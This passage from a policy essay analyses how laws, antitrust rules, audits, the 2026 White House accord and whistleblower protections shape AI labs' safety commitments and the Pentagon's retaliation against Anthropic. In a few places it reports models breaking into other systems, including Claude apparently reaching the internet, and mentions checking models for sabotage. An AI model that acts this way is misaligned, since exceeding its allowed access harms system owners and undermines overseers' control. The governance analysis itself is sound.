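Outsiders cannot count the concerns a lab's employees never voiced or the tests it never ran, and even the lab may not know what it has failed to disclose. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026, before its dispute with the Pentagon became a crisis, but the company did not discover it until August. Its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. An outsider who knew only about the seven-month gap could easily have concluded that the company had kept quiet out of fear.

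Anonymous surveys of lab employees could measure self-censorship. Employees who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to answer, so survey researchers use a method that doesn't require anyone to admit to staying quiet. They give half the respondents a list of four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same list plus a fifth statement, such as "I have kept a safety concern to myself because I feared the government's reaction." If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, about 20% of employees have kept quiet for that reason.

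A survey now would lack a baseline from before February 2026. Researchers could partly compensate by comparing labs that depend on military contracts with labs that do not, and by asking separately about fear of the government, of lawsuits and of employers. If employees keep quiet about concerns mostly because of confidentiality agreements, the government's treatment of Anthropic is not the main problem.

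Leaks can reveal what a company decided not to publish, such as a paragraph removed from a draft report. But people tend to leak dramatic documents, and not running a test seldom produces one. A leak can also make later leaks less likely if executives respond by no longer putting sensitive opinions in writing, as they might after the publication of Amodei's memo.

Outside evaluators could see much more. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which initially runs for eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. An evaluator with that access could compare the tests a lab planned with those it ran, and its internal findings with its published ones. But the lab has to grant access, and a lab with something to hide is less likely to grant it.

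Evaluators would also need to know why a test did not take place. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet. In a simple count of tests, that responsible decision would look the same as an attempt to avoid bad news.

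## What protects a commitment from being penalized

A law that binds every lab to a restriction reduces C, the cost of the restriction, because rivals can no longer gain by omitting it. Limits on how the government treats its suppliers reduce q, the chance of retaliation, and R, its size. By December 2026, laws binding every lab gave labs more protection than limits on the government did.

### Laws that bind every lab

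California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the labs' voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. GovAI describes those frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report to the EU's AI Office |
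| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Timing | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025, fines a year later |

The EU code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding and sets the fines. A lab that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show compliance some other way.

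Suppose that, of the 40 units a lab lost by adopting a restriction in the earlier example, 25 came from losing customers and time to rivals. If a law made every rival adopt the same restriction, each lab would lose only the other 15. A lab would earn less of a reputation for doing what the law required, but it would also need that reputation less, because the fine would give it a reason to comply.

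SB 53 requires every large developer to have a framework, but each writes its own, so a lab can still gain an advantage by promising less than its rivals. The law does more to equalize the burden of disclosing risks. GovAI found that Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the same information that labs must now give regulators under SB 53 and the EU code. A rival therefore saves little work by not writing such a report, although it can still avoid the publicity.

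None of these laws requires the two limits that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping. A lab that refuses to let the military use its model for mass surveillance therefore can't tell the Pentagon that California law requires it to refuse.

### How fines can reward vague promises

SB 53 fines a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a lab that promises more has more ways to break the law. Suppose a precise promise is worth 5 units more to a lab's reputation than a vague one. The lab thinks there is a 20% chance that it will break the precise promise, and a 2% chance that anyone could prove it had broken the vague one. If the lab would lose more than about 28 units by being caught (5 divided by the 0.18 difference in probability), it does better with the vague promise.

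California's fine would rarely be large. For a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. But the reputational damage from an official finding that a lab had broken its safety promises could hurt it far more than the California fine.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A company in that position can protect itself from the next accusation by making the clause clearer and less demanding.

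SB 53 offers some protection against labs weakening their commitments. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a promise gets weaker. A legislature could go further and set minimum requirements, such as tests that every lab must run, which labs could not avoid by softening the wording of their frameworks.

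Labs can also separate what they promise the state from what they promise the public. According to GovAI, Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. This lets the company set ambitious goals in its Responsible Scaling Policy without risking a fine each time it misses one. But it also puts the company's boldest promises in the document the state has the least power to enforce. SB 53 still bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a lab makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

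### Attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a national policy. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarizes a White House proposal to override state laws without creating a new regulator. The proposal was not yet law in July.

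In June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft AI bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Senators from both parties were negotiating a separate safety bill, but *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that they disagreed about how far it should go.

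For a lab worried about its rivals, whether the rules remain matters more than who makes them. A federal law with duties as strict as California's would protect careful labs just as well, and in every state. A federal law that overrode California's with weaker duties would again put labs that go first at a disadvantage, much as the truck makers were after Washington removed California's authority over emissions.

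### Why acting together is safer, and when it is illegal

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic and still get leading models because Google, OpenAI and xAI were willing to supply them. If all four companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, do without the leading American models, or try to compel a company to supply one. But each company would have been tempted to give in first and collect the contracts the others had refused.

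A binding agreement among the labs would remove that temptation, but antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing on what they will sell and on what terms. Good motives are a weak defense in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider whether that was true.

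A joint commitment can quickly attract a lawsuit. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic and the other three companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that an agreed slowdown makes subscriptions worth less. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so even a small loss per subscriber could add up to very large damages.

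The subscribers object to what they call "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their case may fail if the executives only expressed similar opinions in public, since that is not necessarily an agreement. But the suit gives a lab's lawyers a reason to discourage even public support for a rival's safety proposal.

Other kinds of cooperation carry much less risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several, including testing each other's models, sharing accident reports, pooling computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and neither had to sell less as a result. An agreed pause is the most exposed of these to penalties because it restricts what customers can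 buy, but it would also do the most to stop a race.

Felstead points out that fear of an antitrust case can deter labs even if the fear is mistaken. In 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which made that fear harder to dispel.

### The argument over an antitrust exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that labs did not need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to the headline, the administration thinks the labs want protection from competitors.

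Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum have made the same accusation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A company in the lead loses less from a slowdown than one trying to catch up, and may even gain. This is a good reason for someone other than the labs to set the terms of any pause.

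An exemption also has little political support. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill. But FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that request regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His agency made the truck makers renounce their agreement with California.

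In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts chosen by the Chamber, a business lobby. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver implies.

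However, a business review letter states only what the Justice Department intends to do, and does not stop subscribers from suing. A 1984 law offers a little more protection. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture generally owe only actual damages, not triple, if they lose an antitrust case over it. That could help labs that develop safety tests together, but would be much less useful to labs that agreed to stop training.

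### Auditors and the White House accord

An outside audit makes a lab's safety claims easier to believe, which increases B, the reputation the lab earns from its restraint. It could also reduce one motive for retaliation. The Pentagon argued that it could not know how Anthropic's future models would behave. An auditor trusted by both sides could check each new model for signs of sabotage. But an audit would not have satisfied an official who objected to limits that Anthropic had openly written into the contract.

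Labs have mostly audited themselves. GovAI points out that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that its policy requires outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic replied that no well-established organizations existed to do more. GovAI answered that a commitment to use such organizations would help create them.

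The White House accord of September 29, 2026, may create that demand. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers a company should have: controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed that their models should not break into other people's systems, after several had disclosed such incidents.

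The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six companies agreed to do the following:

- By December 31, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

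The auditors have no deadline. The companies will hire them a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing which standards to check against. Each company will also apparently set its own minimum, so, as under SB 53, a lab with low standards could pass more easily than one with high standards. The accord does at least call for auditors to check whether the controls work, whereas early reviewers in the chemical industry checked only that a company had a plan.

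### Is a promise to the government safer from the government?

An administration that takes credit for a promise would look foolish punishing a company for keeping it. It also has a stake in the accord succeeding, because the case for regulation would be stronger if the labs ignored it. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented the accord as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The White House is therefore probably less likely to penalize a lab that delays a model because its auditor found a fault than one that delays it for its own reasons.

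But that protection extends only to the accord's four layers, which concern how labs control their own models, not what a customer may do. Anthropic signed the accord four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and it remained excluded. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic, is now a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines with the six companies.

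The Pentagon's conduct shows the risk of relying on official approval. It awarded Anthropic an agreement in July 2025 despite the company's two limits, then punished the company about eight months later for refusing to drop them. The accord creates no legal requirements, so a lab would have trouble enforcing it against a government that changed its mind. Approval can also end when the officials who gave it leave, as Smith & Wesson found after the Clinton administration left office.

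Writing the accord into law would give labs firmer protection and, according to the accord itself, may eventually make sense. A law could also bind Microsoft and Amazon, which joined the White House commitments of 2023 but are not among the accord's six signatories.

### Protecting people and companies that report dangers

SB 53 forbids labs from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer in another department who notices a problem may have no protection. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would give AI whistleblowers wider protection.

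SB 53's penalties and whistleblower protections could stop labs from skipping tests to avoid bad results. If a lab commits to a test in its framework and then skips it, the lab has violated SB 53, and a protected employee can report the violation to the attorney general. But if the lab commits only to test "as appropriate", the employee may have nothing to report. Vague frameworks therefore weaken both the whistleblower protections and the penalties.

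A safe harbor would protect a lab when it discloses a danger, whereas whistleblower rules protect people from their employer. California gives labs more limited protection. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the state can keep the report out of public records. This spares the lab some publicity but does not stop a plaintiff from suing over the incident.

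Safe harbors and whistleblower protection work better together. In the earlier example of a lab deciding whether to test its model, the penalty for a known danger was 20 and a hidden result had a 10% chance of leaking, so hiding a result carried an expected penalty of 2. A safe harbor that reduced the penalty only for labs that publish would have to cut it to 2 before publishing was no worse for the lab than hiding the result. If stronger whistleblower protection raised the chance of a leak to 50%, cutting the penalty to 10 would be enough.

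Lawmakers could create a safe harbor for reporting by barring plaintiffs from using a lab's timely and complete accident report as evidence. Reporting would then not make the case against the lab easier to win, but plaintiffs could still prove it in other ways. The safe harbor should not remove liability for the harm itself, since a lab that never had to pay for an accident would have less reason to prevent one.

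In October 2026 a House Democrat floated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Greater liability would give labs more reason to find and fix dangers but, without protection for reports, also more reason to keep quiet about what they found.

No safe harbor of this kind would stop a president from denouncing a lab over its report, or an agency from buying elsewhere.

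### Limiting the government to saying no

The most direct protection against retaliation would be a rule that an agency may decline a supplier's terms but may not punish the supplier for offering them. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement accounted for at most 5% of the revenue the company feared losing. If such a rule reduced R in the original example from 100 to 5, the commitment would still pay even if the firm were certain to lose the contract. The rule would protect a lab that sold mainly to the military much less, because most of its potential loss would come from the contract itself.

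Judge Lin's ruling comes close to imposing such a rule, but the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 procurement law leaves a large gap. CCIA explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean simply to arrange, operate or control something skillfully, so it considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson objected in dissent that any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable would then count as a risk.

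Congress could close the gap by requiring evidence of hostile or covert intent. It could also require agencies to try less drastic measures first and forbid them to interfere with a contractor's unrelated business. If the full D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear the case, it could narrow the law too, but a later court or Congress could widen it again.

The opposing argument is that a government must be free to demand any lawful use of what it buys, because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not a software company's chief executive. This objection is stronger when there are fewer suppliers. If three or four labs make all the best models and insist on the same limits, a government that rejects those limits has to go without the best models, and the labs are in effect making military policy. Reforms that protect one lab from retaliation could give several labs together more power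 than most people would want.

A rule limited to direct contracts would also be too narrow. If the Pentagon refused to buy Claude but a contractor built it into a targeting system, the department would still depend on a model whose restrictions it had rejected. It therefore needs some power to keep a product out of the systems it buys. A reasonable rule would grant that power but would not let the department stop the contractor from using Claude where the department has no such need, such as in answering customers' emails.

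Legislators could also settle the disputed limits themselves. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. If the provision became law, an "any lawful use" term would no longer cover weapons that kill without human authority, so a lab could keep its model out of them without refusing anything. OpenAI's contract would also become stricter, because its limit on autonomous weapons follows the law.

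This would answer the complaint that companies are overruling elected officials, but it would not help a lab that thinks its model is too unreliable for a use that Congress has allowed. A limit on mass surveillance would need its own law. Until there is one, a lab that wants that limit has to ask for it in a contract and risk being penalized.
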